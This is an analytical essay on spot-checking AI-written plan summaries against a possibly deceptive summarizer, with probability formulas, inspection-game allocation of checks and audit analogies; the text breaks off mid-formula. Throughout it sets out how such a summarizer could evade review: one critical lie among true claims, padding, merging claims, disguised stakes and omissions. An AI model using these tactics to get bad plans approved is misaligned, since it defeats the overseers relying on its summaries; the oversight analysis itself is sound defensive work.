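# Random spot checks of an AI's plan summary when the summarizer may be lying

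## The plan, the summary and the deceptive summarizer

A plan summary is a list of separate claims that stands in for a plan its readers cannot examine in full. AI systems can now write plans, for a software project or a change to a power grid, that are longer than any committee will read or that depend on steps no member can follow. The people who approve or reject these plans read a summary instead, and an AI system, the summarizer, may have written it. This is a sensible division of labour if the summarizer is honest and competent, but otherwise people may approve a plan quite different from the one they read about.

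The obvious precaution is a spot check, in which someone picks a few of the summary's claims at random and checks each against the relevant part of the plan. Factory inspectors have long accepted or rejected whole lots of goods based on a sample, which works well because nobody has deliberately hidden the defects. But a summarizer trying to get a bad plan approved can put its whole falsehood into one claim and keep every other claim true. The value of a random check against such a summarizer depends partly on probability and partly on how people organise the check.

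### Approving work that nobody has read

The situation is already common in AI development, at least for code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of each company's new code. Anthropic also reports that as of August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the work. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They also quote a pseudonymous colleague of his who sees no real choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model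 read what the first copy produced, which in effect makes the second copy a summarizer.

Self-reports and individual researchers' remarks are weak evidence of how much people read, so the paper's measurements on public code repositories are useful. Among proposed code changes with no detectable AI use, about 80% had a formal review by a human other than the author. For accounts that pushed through 300 or more changes in a quarter, the share fell below 30%. Some of that drop comes from the mix of repositories, since the median was 40% in a constant panel of active ones. The high-volume accounts are also selected by volume, whether or not they use AI. Still, both figures are lower than those accounts' rate of around 50% in early 2024.

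A plan may be too long or too difficult for people to check in full, and the two problems affect spot checks differently. If the plan is only too long, an auditor can settle any single claim about it in an afternoon, but there are too many claims to check them all. If it is too difficult, even one check may go wrong. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight well before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. If they are right, there will be a period when individual checks are still mostly dependable but checking everything is impossible. Spot checks look most promising in that period.

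Checking everything would also cost too much. *The Checking Problem* (2026), an analysis of AI in regulated firms, considers the possibility that the cost of checking, more than the frequency of errors, limits how far firms can use AI output. Where a check is much cheaper than the work, as when software copies fields out of a form, a firm can review every item and still save money. In work that depends on judgement, a check costs nearly as much as making the decision from scratch. Most plans worth worrying about seem closer to judgement work, because verifying every claim about a complicated plan means redoing a good part of the planning.

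### The 2012 dispute over an AI that only presents plans

The idea of an AI that shows people plans and leaves them to act is older than the systems that now do this. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put it forward in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a criticism of a research organisation devoted to the risks of advanced AI. He thought the institute had neglected a distinction between tools and agents. An agent, in his account, calculates which action would maximise some parameter and then takes that action. A tool does the same calculation and then summarises it "in a user-friendly manner", including the action, the intermediate outcomes to expect and other actions that would also score well.

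Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change some settings and get another. The software gains nothing if the user accepts its first suggestion, so it has no motive to deceive. Karnofsky held that the same would be true of a far more capable tool, and that there was "no reason to expect its step (2) to be deceptive", where step (2) is the summary. He did allow that a tool might make an honest mistake, such as misinterpreting a question and ranking the wrong option first.

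Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, replied the same year that the summary step is far from trivial. A chess computer's true reason for moving a pawn is a search tree with billions of branches. If a planning system proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will supposedly cure cancer, people cannot verify for themselves that the protein will fold as promised. Requiring plans to be understandable doesn't help much, because the program still has to choose one explanation from many, and the choice depends on the standard it uses. If it judges explanations by how good the outcome is, and not by how accurately the user understands it, the program might state something false because doing so leads the user to an outcome it scores highly. Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain. He also conceded that he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain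 when a human "approves a suggestion" made by an AI.

Karnofsky's argument is sound for a program in which nothing favours summaries that win approval over summaries that are true, which is probably the case for route planners. It gets weaker once developers train a summarizer on people's reactions to its summaries, because the training then rewards whatever pleases the reader. That falls well short of showing that such a summarizer lies, but it means that nobody can rule out deception just because the system only presents plans. Karnofsky later wrote, in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, that his view of the importance of risks from advanced AI had changed "fairly dramatically".

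The dispute also suggests a way to talk about lying without assuming much about what goes on inside a machine. Calling a summarizer deceptive, or saying that it "wants" a plan approved, need only mean that the process that produces its claims selects them for their effect on approval, and will select a false one if that works better.

### Claims, checks and the running example

A claim is one statement in the plan summary that is true or false on its own. It can be false because the summary misdescribes the plan, as when the summary says "the old control system stays connected for thirty days" but the plan disconnects it on the first day. It can also be false because the summary accurately repeats a mistake in the plan, as when both say "the old system can carry the full load" and it can't. The auditor is the person or team that draws claims at random and checks them. A check must compare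 one claim with both the plan and the world, and it ends in a verdict of true or false.

A claim in the summary is critical if its falsity alone would make approving the plan a mistake. For example, a claim about whether operators can override the new software is critical, but one about the colour of the new control panels is not.

Suppose an AI system has written a plan to replace the control software of a regional power grid. The summarizer describes the plan in 200 claims. One of them is false, and it is critical. The auditor has the time and money for 20 checks. The sampling rate is the number of checks, m, divided by the number of claims, n, which here is 20/200, or 10%.

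Researchers already split long documents into claims. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes an AI system for scientific research, includes a test in which the researchers extracted 50 claims from each of several AI-written reports, corrupted 25 of each 50, and measured whether an AI auditor with access to the record of the research could pick out the corrupted ones. This is a sensible way to measure an auditor's skill, but false claims are much rarer in the power-grid example. With half the claims false, a random sample of five would include at least one false claim about 97 times in 100, whereas the auditor of the grid plan has to find one false claim among 200.

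### Three kinds of summarizer

How much a clean result on 20 checks is worth depends on what sort of summarizer wrote the list.

A careless summarizer makes mistakes at random. It misreads a table or confuses two dates, and a critical claim is no more likely to be wrong than a trivial one. If 10 of the 200 claims are critical, a single random mistake affects a critical claim only 5% of the time, so most of the mistakes an auditor misses do no harm to the decision. Someone who has checked a thousand claims from earlier summaries also has a fair idea of the error rate in the next one.

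Random checks are very good at exposing a summarizer that lies often. If 40 of the 200 claims in the summary are false, 20 random checks will include at least one of them about 99 times in 100. Bodkin and colleagues use the same arithmetic to find out whether research staff understand the AI-written work they are responsible for. If staff would fail on a quarter of all contributions, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. The calculation assumes that failures are independent of one another, which is reasonable for a gradual loss of understanding across an organisation but not for an opponent who chooses where to fail.

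The single-lie summarizer tells the truth 199 times and lies once, about a critical claim. In the power-grid example, 20 random checks have a 10% chance of including that claim, so the bad plan gets through 90% of the time. The audit misses a careless summarizer's single mistake just as often, but that mistake is critical only one time in 20, so the chance of a wrong approval is 4.5%. Both cases have one false claim and 20 checks, so the difference comes entirely from how likely the false claim is to be critical.

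It makes sense to judge an audit by how well it catches a single lie. When the number of claims checked at random is fixed, extra false claims can only raise the chance of catching one, so any guarantee against one false claim also holds against more. A summarizer that was good at getting bad plans approved would also stop at one lie if one were enough, since a second would add risk and gain nothing. A record of accurate summaries doesn't rule this out, because the summarizer can describe every harmless plan accurately and save the lie for the plan where it counts. People also want oversight most when they cannot vouch for the system they oversee. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) observes that scalable oversight, the problem of accurately supervising increasingly powerful AI models, matters especially when nobody knows whether any AI model is trustworthy.

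In many real plans, a single lie is hard to sustain. Disconnecting the old control system early, for example, also changes the budget and staffing table, so true claims about those would expose a lie about the timing. The summarizer may therefore need several lies instead of one, which improves the auditor's chances. But this depends on the list containing claims that overlap in the right places, and the summarizer writes the list. Relying on such overlap seems unwise without a rule that requires it.

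### What the set-up takes for granted

No published protocol seems to exist for spot-checking plan summaries against a deceptive summarizer, so what such a check guarantees has to be inferred from related results. The nearest work is *More Claims, Less Evidence* by Bańka and Chudziak (2026), which models how far a reviewer should trust an AI-generated text after checking a few of its claims at random and finding no errors. The longer the text, the less trust a clean sample justifies. With two false claims and five checks, an unreliable text of 10 claims passes 22% of the time, and one of 80 claims passes 88% of the time. A reviewer who starts at even odds should be about 82% confident in the short text after a pass, but only 53% confident in the long one. Bańka and Chudziak built their test texts from benchmark claims with known labels, assumed every check was perfect, and left claims of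 unequal importance for later work. Their model also doesn't include anyone placing errors on purpose. A deceptive summarizer could still exploit the effect of length, because it decides how long the summary is and can add true but unimportant claims to make a lie less likely to be checked.

The power-grid example rests on four assumptions, none of which is safe. It assumes that an auditor can judge each claim separately, so that checking claim 137 doesn't require first checking the other 199. It also assumes that the draw is random and that the summarizer cannot predict it. A summarizer that knows which 20 claims the auditor will check can escape detection by putting its lie in one of the other 180.

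A random spot check also assumes that the text is fixed before the auditor picks a claim. If the summarizer can reword the claim or produce new evidence afterward, the check tests only how fast the summarizer can cover up a lie. Bodkin and colleagues address a similar problem in the audits they propose for people, since staff might study their own project the night before. They suggest holding the audit meeting at short notice and grading what people understood when they approved the work, disregarding anything they have learned since.

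The last assumption is that the auditor who draws the false claim recognises it as false. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, drops this assumption and uses two error rates, one for how often a check passes a false claim and one for how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates have to be supplied separately for each application. Handing the checks to another AI may not help, because an auditor trained similarly to the author may miss the same errors. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research, acknowledges that risk in its own implementation, where the same AI prepares the material and audits it. The paper suggests repeating a sample of the audits with a different model or a human reviewer, but reports no measurement of how often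 the framework finds a discrepancy.

A reliable check also requires the auditor to have access to the plan. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops methods for a weak verifier to check the work of a powerful AI. Its verifier has a full description of the computation but lacks the power to run it. The paper leaves open the case in which the verifier has no such description. The auditor of the grid plan has the easier case. The auditor can read any page of the plan, but has time to check only 20 of the 200 places where the summary might be false.

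## The chance of catching one false claim

The 10% chance of catching the lie in the power-grid summary comes from a short formula that works for any number of claims, checks and lies. Suppose k of the n claims are false, and the auditor draws m different claims at random, with every possible set of m equally likely. Write C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m things from n, which is also the number of samples the auditor could draw. A sample misses every lie only if all its claims come from the n − k true ones, and there are C(n − k, m) samples like that. The chance of drawing at least one false claim is therefore

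1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

If k = 1, the fraction reduces to (n − m)/n and the whole expression to m/n, the sampling rate. This is because each claim, including the false one, has the same chance m/n of being in the sample. If the summarizer cannot predict the draw, moving the false claim elsewhere in the list does not lower the chance of catching it.

The chance of missing all k lies is a product of k factors, (n − m)/n × (n − m − 1)/(n − 1) × …. If the power-grid summary contains two lies, 20 checks miss both with probability 180/200 × 179/199, or about 81%, so the auditor draws at least one of them about 19% of the time. When lies make up a small share of the list, the product is close to (1 − r)^k, where r is the sampling rate. *vVote* (2014), the design of a verifiable voting system, uses this approximation for random checks on incorrectly constructed ballots.

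An auditor could also select each claim independently with probability p. The chance of selecting at least one of k lies is then exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k, or p for a single lie. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) offers both methods for spot-checking a private dataset. Their chances of catching a bad item can differ when bad items are common. If half of 100 items are bad, a draw of exactly one item finds a bad one 50% of the time, but independent selection at 1% does so only 39.5% of the time, because it often selects nothing. An auditor with a fixed budget will probably prefer the fixed-size draw, since independent selection at 10% might select 12 claims or 28.

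The table shows the results of these formulas for a summary of 200 claims, assuming for now that the auditor recognises every false claim in the sample.

| False claims (k) | Chance that 20 checks include one | Chance with independent selection at 10% | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 190 |
| 2 | 19% | 19% | 155 |
| 5 | 41% | 41% | 90 |
| 10 | 66% | 65% | 51 |
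| 20 | 89% | 88% | 27 |

If only one of the 200 claims is a lie, each check adds half a percentage point to the chance of catching it. If ten are lies, the first 51 checks bring the chance of catching at least one to 95%, and the other 149 add only five points in total. Spot checks owe their good reputation to cases like the second, where a small sample will probably catch a lie.

The same pattern holds for longer lists. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, gives sample sizes for checking election results against paper ballots. Among 500 objects, finding at least one bad object with 95% probability takes 129 checks if ten are bad and 475 if only one is. The paper also gives a formula simple enough for election officials to use on a pocket calculator. To find at least one of k bad objects among n with probability c, the number of checks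 is (n − (k − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/k)), rounded up. The result is never too small, and in the paper's tests it was never more than one too large. When k = 1, the formula becomes n × c, so a 95% chance of catching a single false claim requires checking 95% of the claims.

### Why election auditors can use smaller samples

Aslam and colleagues assume an opponent who corrupts as few objects as necessary, which is also the right assumption about a deceptive summarizer. Their sample sizes are manageable because stealing an election usually requires corrupting more than one precinct. They assume a cheat would change at most 20% of the votes in any precinct, since a bigger change would look suspicious. To overturn a 1% margin in a county with 400 precincts of equal size, the cheat has to corrupt at least ten of them. The auditors need to catch only one of the ten, and checking 103 precincts gives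 them a 95% chance of doing so.

The election auditor gets k = 10 from the arithmetic of votes and a guess about what people would notice. A plan summary has no similar minimum, so its auditor has to plan for k = 1 unless the decision is designed to tolerate a few false claims.

### Rules that assume a failure rate

Some sample-size rules from statistics sound much more encouraging. The best known is the rule of three, under which a tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure after testing enough items to expect three. If a fraction f of items fail, that takes 3/f tests. The chance that t independent tests all miss is (1 − f)^t, which is close to e^(−ft) when f is small, and this falls to 5% when ft is about 3.

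The rule doesn't depend on the size of the list. Aslam and colleagues explain this with an analogy to sand. If a fixed fraction of well-mixed grains are black, a handful will contain a black grain whether it comes from a cup or a beach. But a summarizer that tells one lie puts a single black grain in the sand, however much sand there is, so an auditor's handful is much less likely to contain it on a beach than in a cup.

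For one lie in 200 claims, f is 0.5% and the rule gives 600 tests, three times the number of claims. This is possible because the rule allows the auditor to draw the same claim more than once. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) corrects for these wasteful repeats by calculating the expected number of different items in such a sample. That number is n(1 − e^(−3/k)), or about 190 for one lie in 200 claims. The rule of three therefore agrees with the table when the auditor uses the right failure rate, and misleads only when someone applies a failure rate from ordinary mistakes to a deliberate lie.

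Bodkin and colleagues recommend 17 comprehension audits based on a failure rate of a quarter, which would mean 50 false claims among the 200 in the power-grid summary. If only one claim is false, 17 checks have an 8.5% chance of finding it, and even 90 checks have only a 45% chance. One false claim in 200 is a failure rate of 0.5%, for which their formula gives 919 audits. When failures are rare, they suggest relying on other evidence about where to look.

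### When the auditor draws the lie and misses it

The auditor may draw the false claim, study it and pass it as true. Call the chance of recognising a false claim, once drawn, the check sensitivity, s. The detection probability is the chance that the audit both draws a false claim and recognises it as false. For one lie it is

s × m/n

At s = 0.7, which is only an illustrative figure, the 20 checks in the power-grid example catch the lie 7% of the time. Checking all 200 claims gets the auditor to 70% and no further. With a sensitivity below 0.95, no number of single checks gives a 95% chance of catching one lie. (False alarms matter less here, because an auditor who thinks a claim is false will presumably look again before rejecting the plan.)

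If the summary contains several false claims, the chance P(j) that the sample includes exactly j of the k false claims is C(k, j) × C(n − k, m − j) / C(n, m). The auditor misses all j of them with probability (1 − s)^j, so the detection probability is the sum of P(j) × (1 − (1 − s)^j) over all possible values of j. *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for checking datasets before a sale, uses a sum of this form. Its sensitivity can fall below 1 because its checker examines only some of the layers of a neural network's computation for each sampled data point. If the cheat has altered a single layer, the chance of noticing is at least the share of layers examined.

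For the summary of 200 claims, a sensitivity of 0.7 gives the following:

| False claims (k) | Detection probability with 20 checks | Detection probability with all 200 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 70% |
| 2 | 14% | 91% |
| 5 | 31% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 52% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 78% | over 99.9% |

The same calculation applies to veterinary inspections. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* (Brunner, 2020) considers a shipment of 100 salamanders, three of which carry a dangerous fungus. If a skin swab detects 80% of infections, inspectors must swab 79 animals for a 95% chance of at least one positive. With a perfect test, they would need to swab 63. If only one salamander were infected, the 80% swab would miss it a fifth of the time even if inspectors swabbed all 100.

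These figures assume that each miss is independent of the others, which may overstate the chance that an auditor catches a lie in a plan summary. If all ten lies are of a kind the auditor cannot recognise, the auditor is no more likely to catch one than if there were only one lie.

Only the product of s and m matters for catching a single lie, so the auditor can trade careful checks for more numerous ones. Suppose a more careful check takes twice as long and never misses. The auditor then has time for 10 of them, which catch the lie 5% of the time, compared with 7% for 20 quick checks at s = 0.7. Using the quick check twice on each of 10 claims catches it only about 4.6% of the time, even if the second check is independent of the first. As long as most of the list goes unchecked, the auditor should choose the kind of check with the most sensitivity per hour. Once the auditor has checked every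 claim, extra care is the only way to improve the chance of catching the lie.

Even a 7% or 10% chance of detection might discourage lying if the penalty is large enough. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that, with a 10% chance of detection, a cheat who cares only about average gains does at least as well by being honest if the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from escaping. At 7%, the loss has to be about 13 times the gain. It is unclear how far this applies to an AI summarizer. Developers could penalise discovered lies heavily in training, but a later penalty does little to deter a summarizer that needs only one approval.

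### What a clean audit permits one to conclude

Suppose the auditor checks 20 claims and all of them pass. An honest summary always passes if there are no false alarms, but a summary with one lie also passes 90% of the time, even if the checks never miss a lie they examine. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the summary is honest.

Bayes' rule says how weak. Let q be the auditor's probability, before the audit, that the summary contains one lie, and let d be the detection probability. After a clean audit, the probability of a lie is

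q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If the auditor starts with a 50% probability that the summary contains a false claim, a clean audit with d = 10% lowers it to 47%, or only to 48% if s = 0.7. Such an audit should leave the auditor about as trusting or suspicious of the summarizer as before. A clean check of all 200 claims with s = 0.7 would lower the probability to 23%, and a clean audit with d = 95% would lower it to just under 5%.

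A clean audit can raise the probability that a summary contains exactly one lie. Suppose the auditor doesn't know what kind of summarizer wrote the list, and gives a 50% chance to an honest summary, 25% to a summary with one lie and 25% to a summary with 40 false claims. Twenty checks would almost certainly catch at least one of the 40 false claims, so finding none nearly rules out that kind of summary. The probability that the summary is honest then rises from 50% to about 69%, but the probability that it contains a single lie also rises, from 25% to about 31%.

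Auditors who don't want to assign a probability to their suspicions can instead ask how many false claims would make a clean sample very unlikely. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) applies this approach to relevant documents missed by a search, using a random sample of the discarded documents. If an auditor randomly checks 20 of 200 claims and finds none false, the same method rules out 27 or more false claims at 95% confidence, provided that the checks are perfect. Treating the draws as independent gives a slightly more cautious threshold of 28. Even the lower threshold isn't very reassuring when one false claim can ruin the plan, since as many as 26 could remain.

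Veterinary authorities make a similar statement when they declare a country free of a cattle disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, note that certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test. In practice, authorities choose a "design prevalence", a low level that they assume the infection would at least reach if it were present, and calculate the chance of missing it at that level. Assuming a minimum level is more plausible for an infection, which can spread between animals, than for a lie. For the power-grid summary, the design prevalence would have to be one claim in 200.

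### Padding and splitting the list

If the summarizer pads the power-grid summary with 200 true but trivial claims, 20 checks will catch the lie 5% of the time instead of 10%. If it adds 1,800, the chance falls to 1%. If the auditor had to check a fixed 10% of claims, the chance would return to 10%, but 2,000 claims would then require 200 checks. Many of those checks may be quick, such as confirming the colour of a control panel. Still, the summarizer can produce padding with less effort than people need to check it, so a limit on the number of claims seems sensible.

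Padding works because each check examines only one claim. Brunner describes a method for testing salamanders that avoids this problem. Inspectors sample the tank water, which contains traces of DNA from every animal, so they don't have to pick out an infected one. With three infected salamanders, 20 water samples give a 95% chance of detection, even if each sample has only a 5% chance of revealing any one infection. The size of the shipment doesn't matter, provided that the extra animals don't interfere with the test. An ordinary plan summary has no equivalent of the tank water, because an auditor who checks claim 12 usually learns nothing about claim 137.

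Splitting is harder to judge than padding, because it can help either the auditor or the summarizer. For example, splitting the claim that all twelve substations in the region have battery backup into one claim per substation lengthens the list to 211 claims. If none of the substations has backup, one false claim has become twelve, and the chance that 20 checks include at least one rises from 10% to about 71%. If only one substation lacks backup, there is still one false claim, and the chance falls slightly, to 9.5%. Each check is much less work, though, because the auditor has to look at one substation instead of twelve. An auditor who uses the saved time for more checks may have a better chance of catching the false claim than before the split.

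Splitting therefore helps most against lies that have to be large to work. Election auditors can benefit from checking many small units because a fraud of a given size has to touch more of them. But a summarizer that needs only one substation to fail can make eleven of the twelve claims true. It could also merge several statements into one long claim so that a tired auditor might overlook the false part. This makes n smaller but also lowers s. It would be safer for the auditor to decide what counts as one claim, or at least to set the rule before the summarizer writes the list.

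Limiting the size of claims does not help when the summary leaves out a fact. Karamuk and colleagues point out that sampling a list shows the quality of the items on it but cannot show that nothing is missing. If the power-grid summary never mentions how long the old control system stays connected, all 200 of its claims can still be true, and checking every one perfectly will find nothing wrong.

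## Weighting the checks by what a lie could cost

An auditor who picks 20 of the power-grid summary's 200 claims uniformly at random will use most of the checks on claims that could be false without changing the decision. Suppose 40 of the claims are critical. The sample will include only four of them on average. If one critical claim is a lie, and a check always detects a lie, the auditor has a 10% chance of catching it. Using all 20 checks on the 40 critical claims raises that chance to 50%. If only ten claims were critical, the auditor could check them all and have ten checks left over.

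If the auditor concentrates the checks on some claims, the summarizer has an incentive to move its lie to the claims that are checked less. Game theory solves this problem neatly when the auditor knows how much each claim matters, but it helps much less when the auditor has been misled about which claims are critical.

### The audit as an inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and another party that would gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to arms control in the 1960s. In an early example, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector allowed to examine a fixed number of items, such as goods from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The other side might have tampered with the whole collection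 of items to make a violation harder to detect.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) restates a version in which the inspector makes m inspections over n periods and the other side violates the agreement in at most one of them. If getting caught ends the game but brings no further penalty, the inspector should choose the m periods uniformly at random, because a violation is worth the same in every period. The violator then escapes with probability 1 − m/n, which for 20 inspections in 200 periods is the same 90% as in the power-grid example.

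The claims in a plan summary have different stakes. Let v_i be the stake of claim i, meaning the loss people would suffer if they approved the plan and claim i were false. The auditor chooses a probability p_i of checking each claim, and these probabilities add up to the number of checks, m. The summarizer then falsifies whichever claim serves it best. If its gain equals people's loss, and checks never miss, it picks the claim with the largest value of

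(1 − p_i) × v_i

The auditor announces the probabilities in advance, but not the draw itself. A summarizer could probably estimate the probabilities from past audits anyway. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) also assumes that the probabilities are known, in its example of a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. It follows the computer-security principle that a protective method should still work when everyone knows how it works.

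### Dividing the checks among the claims

Suppose the auditor wants to keep the expected loss from any single lie down to some level λ. A claim with a stake below λ needs no checks, because a lie about it costs less than λ even if it always succeeds. A claim with a larger stake needs a probability of at least 1 − λ/v_i. The lowest λ the auditor can afford is the one at which these probabilities exactly use up the budget. If K claims have stakes above λ, then

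λ = (K − m) / (the sum of 1/v_i over those K claims)

A lie about any claim that the auditor might check would now cause the same expected loss. To reduce that loss, the auditor would have to raise all K checking probabilities, which would take more checks than the budget allows.

This rule gives every claim the same probability when all stakes are equal, which is the only case where uniform sampling is optimal. If the stakes differ, uniform sampling leaves the claim with the largest stake as the best target for a lie, and the auditor can reduce the worst loss by checking that claim more often and a less important one less often.

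For example, suppose the auditor has time to check only one of five claims, with stakes of 100, 60, 40, 10 and 10. The table compares uniform sampling, sampling in proportion to the stakes (the idea behind the monetary-unit sampling that financial auditors use) and the rule above. For each claim, it shows how much people can expect to lose if the summarizer falsifies that claim.

| Stake | Uniform: chance of a check | Loss | Proportional: chance of a check | Loss | Equalised: chance of a check | Loss |
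|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 80 | 0.455 | 54.5 | 0.613 | 38.7 |
| 60 | 0.200 | 48 | 0.273 | 43.6 | 0.355 | 38.7 |
| 40 | 0.200 | 32 | 0.182 | 32.7 | 0.032 | 38.7 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 8 | 0.045 | 9.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 8 | 0.045 | 9.5 | 0 | 10 |

The equalised rule cuts the worst loss from 80 to 38.7 with the same single check. Always checking the most important claim would be worse, because the summarizer would lie about the second most important one and cause a loss of 60. The equalised rule never checks the two smallest claims, because a lie about either can cause a loss of only 10.

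*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) compares audit probabilities to road tolls, which change where traffic goes. Similarly, each extra check on one claim makes a lie there less attractive and a lie elsewhere relatively more attractive. A deceptive summarizer can put its lie in a part of the summary where auditors have never found a problem. The usual advice to audit where problems are likely is sensible for mistakes, but it needs care when the summarizer may be lying. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, recommends risk-weighted sampling, which puts inspections "where deficiencies are likely".

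Blocki and colleagues prove a similar result for audits that carry a punishment. Under the auditor's best strategy, every target that gets audits would leave the attacker exactly as well off as the target it attacks. Their model has only one check. To make m checks, the auditor needs to draw exactly m claims with unequal probabilities. One method is to lay the probabilities end to end along a line of length m, pick a random starting point between 0 and 1, and check the claims at that point and at every whole unit after it.

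Auditors also have specialties. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several checks by inspectors who can each examine only some of the targets. An electrical engineer might be able to check the grid plan's claims about substations but not those about software contracts. The formula for λ may then assign more checks of one kind than the team can carry out, even though the total fits the budget.

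### Unreliable checks and unknown motives

If the auditor recognises a false claim only 70% of the time, the expected loss becomes (1 − 0.7 × p_i) × v_i. In the five-claim example, the lowest worst-case loss the auditor can achieve rises from 38.7 to about 49. To achieve it, the auditor checks the first claim with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27, and stops checking the third. In this example at least, unreliable checks are a reason to concentrate on fewer claims.

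The auditor must also decide how long to spend on each claim. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses a related problem, in which an inspector has two countries to watch. The inspector should concentrate on one country, chosen at random, if each additional unit of effort adds more to the chance of detection than the one before, and spread the effort over both if each unit adds less. For a plan summary, this suggests long checks of a few random claims when a lie takes hours of work to find, and short checks of many claims when most lies show up quickly.

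One might object that the summarizer doesn't want to cause as much harm as possible. It may only want the plan approved, or want some particular side effect of it. The chapter *Inspector Leadership* (2009) raises a similar doubt about models in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, pointing out that both sides would like to avoid false alarms. But the equalised rule does not depend on the summarizer's motives for its guarantee. Whatever the summarizer wants, a single lie in the five-claim example costs people at most 38.7 on average. An auditor who knew the motives could sometimes do better, by ignoring claims that the summarizer has no reason to falsify. I would be wary of this

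 knowledge, though, since it would have to come from somewhere other than the summarizer.

### Who assigns the stakes

The method depends on the numbers v_i. If the summarizer can influence them, it can make a critical claim look trivial and then lie about it.

Suppose the summarizer persuades the auditor that the claim with a stake of 100 has a stake of only 10. The auditor then applies the rule to stakes of 10, 60, 40, 10 and 10, checks the second claim with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.4, and believes the worst loss is 24. But the summarizer can lie about the first claim with no risk and cause the full loss of 100. Uniform sampling would have held the loss to 80, so weighting by the manipulated stakes is worse than not weighting.

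One option is for the auditor to assign the stakes. The slow part of a check is comparing a claim with the plan and the world, whereas reading 200 short claims and asking what would happen if each were false might take an afternoon. People could also set the stakes by topic before the summarizer writes anything, so that any claim about human override, for example, is automatically rated high.

Neither precaution helps much when a claim's importance depends on a part of the plan that nobody has read. For example, "The new relays use the same connectors as the old ones" is a critical claim if the plan relies on swapping the old relays back in during an emergency, but a checker who hasn't read that part could mistake it for a purchasing detail. The summarizer chooses the wording, so it can also make a critical fact sound minor. The problem is worse for plans that are too difficult to understand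 than for plans that are only too long.

Another reply is to give every claim a minimum chance of being checked, however minor it looks. In the power-grid example with 40 apparently critical claims, the auditor might give every claim at least a 5% chance. The other 160 claims then use eight checks on average, leaving 12 for the 40. The chance of catching a lie about one of the 40 falls from 50% to 30%, while the chance for a critical claim disguised as a minor one rises from zero to 5%.

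That is a lot to give up for a small chance, and raising the minimum doesn't solve the problem. With 20 checks for 200 claims, the minimum chance of checking each claim cannot exceed 10%, and at 10% the auditor is sampling uniformly. So if the summarizer can disguise any claim, no allocation guarantees better than a 10% chance of catching the lie. Weighting helps only when the auditor knows something about the stakes that the summarizer could not manipulate. A small minimum still seems worthwhile, mainly because it occasionally exposes a disguised claim and shows people that their ratings are unreliable.

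The auditor could also check the ratings. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies parties that fake the features they are judged on, and adds audits and penalties that make faking less profitable. If the summarizer supplies the ratings, it could fake them in the same way. When it rates a statement as trivial, it is in effect claiming that the plan would still be acceptable if the statement were false, and the auditor can check a random sample of these claims too. But a single false rating is as hard to find as a single false claim, so checking ratings helps mostly if the penalty for getting caught is large.

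### What a penalty can mean for an AI system

Suppose a lie gains the summarizer G if it succeeds and costs it L if the auditor catches it, compared with telling the truth. With detection probability p, the average gain from lying is (1 − p)G − pL, so lying does not pay when

p ≥ G / (G + L)

Blocki and colleagues credit the approach to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 described good law enforcement as a balance between the cost of crime and the costs of preventing, detecting and punishing it. With a 10% chance of detection, deterrence requires a penalty of nine times the gain, as Karamuk and colleagues calculate. If weighting the checks raises the chance of detection for critical claims to 50%, a penalty equal to the gain is enough.

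It is much less clear what L is for an AI system. The most immediate consequence of getting caught is that people reject the plan. But if the plan is bad enough, they would also have rejected it after an honest summary. The summarizer then loses nothing by lying, so L is zero, and no detection probability below 100% makes honesty the better choice. To deter lying, a penalty has to make getting caught worse than having the plan rejected after an honest summary.

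In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply Becker's approach to an AI solver that answers questions and an AI auditor that decides whether to challenge the answers. The penalty is a training update to the solver's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. They say that training gives a system an incentive to behave in some way only if it makes that behaviour more likely, so their model doesn't require the system to fear punishment.

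Their analysis also has an awkward implication for penalties. When the solver and auditor both respond to rewards, the rates of honesty and auditing at equilibrium are

honesty rate = (c − a) / (c + f)

audit rate = Ω / D

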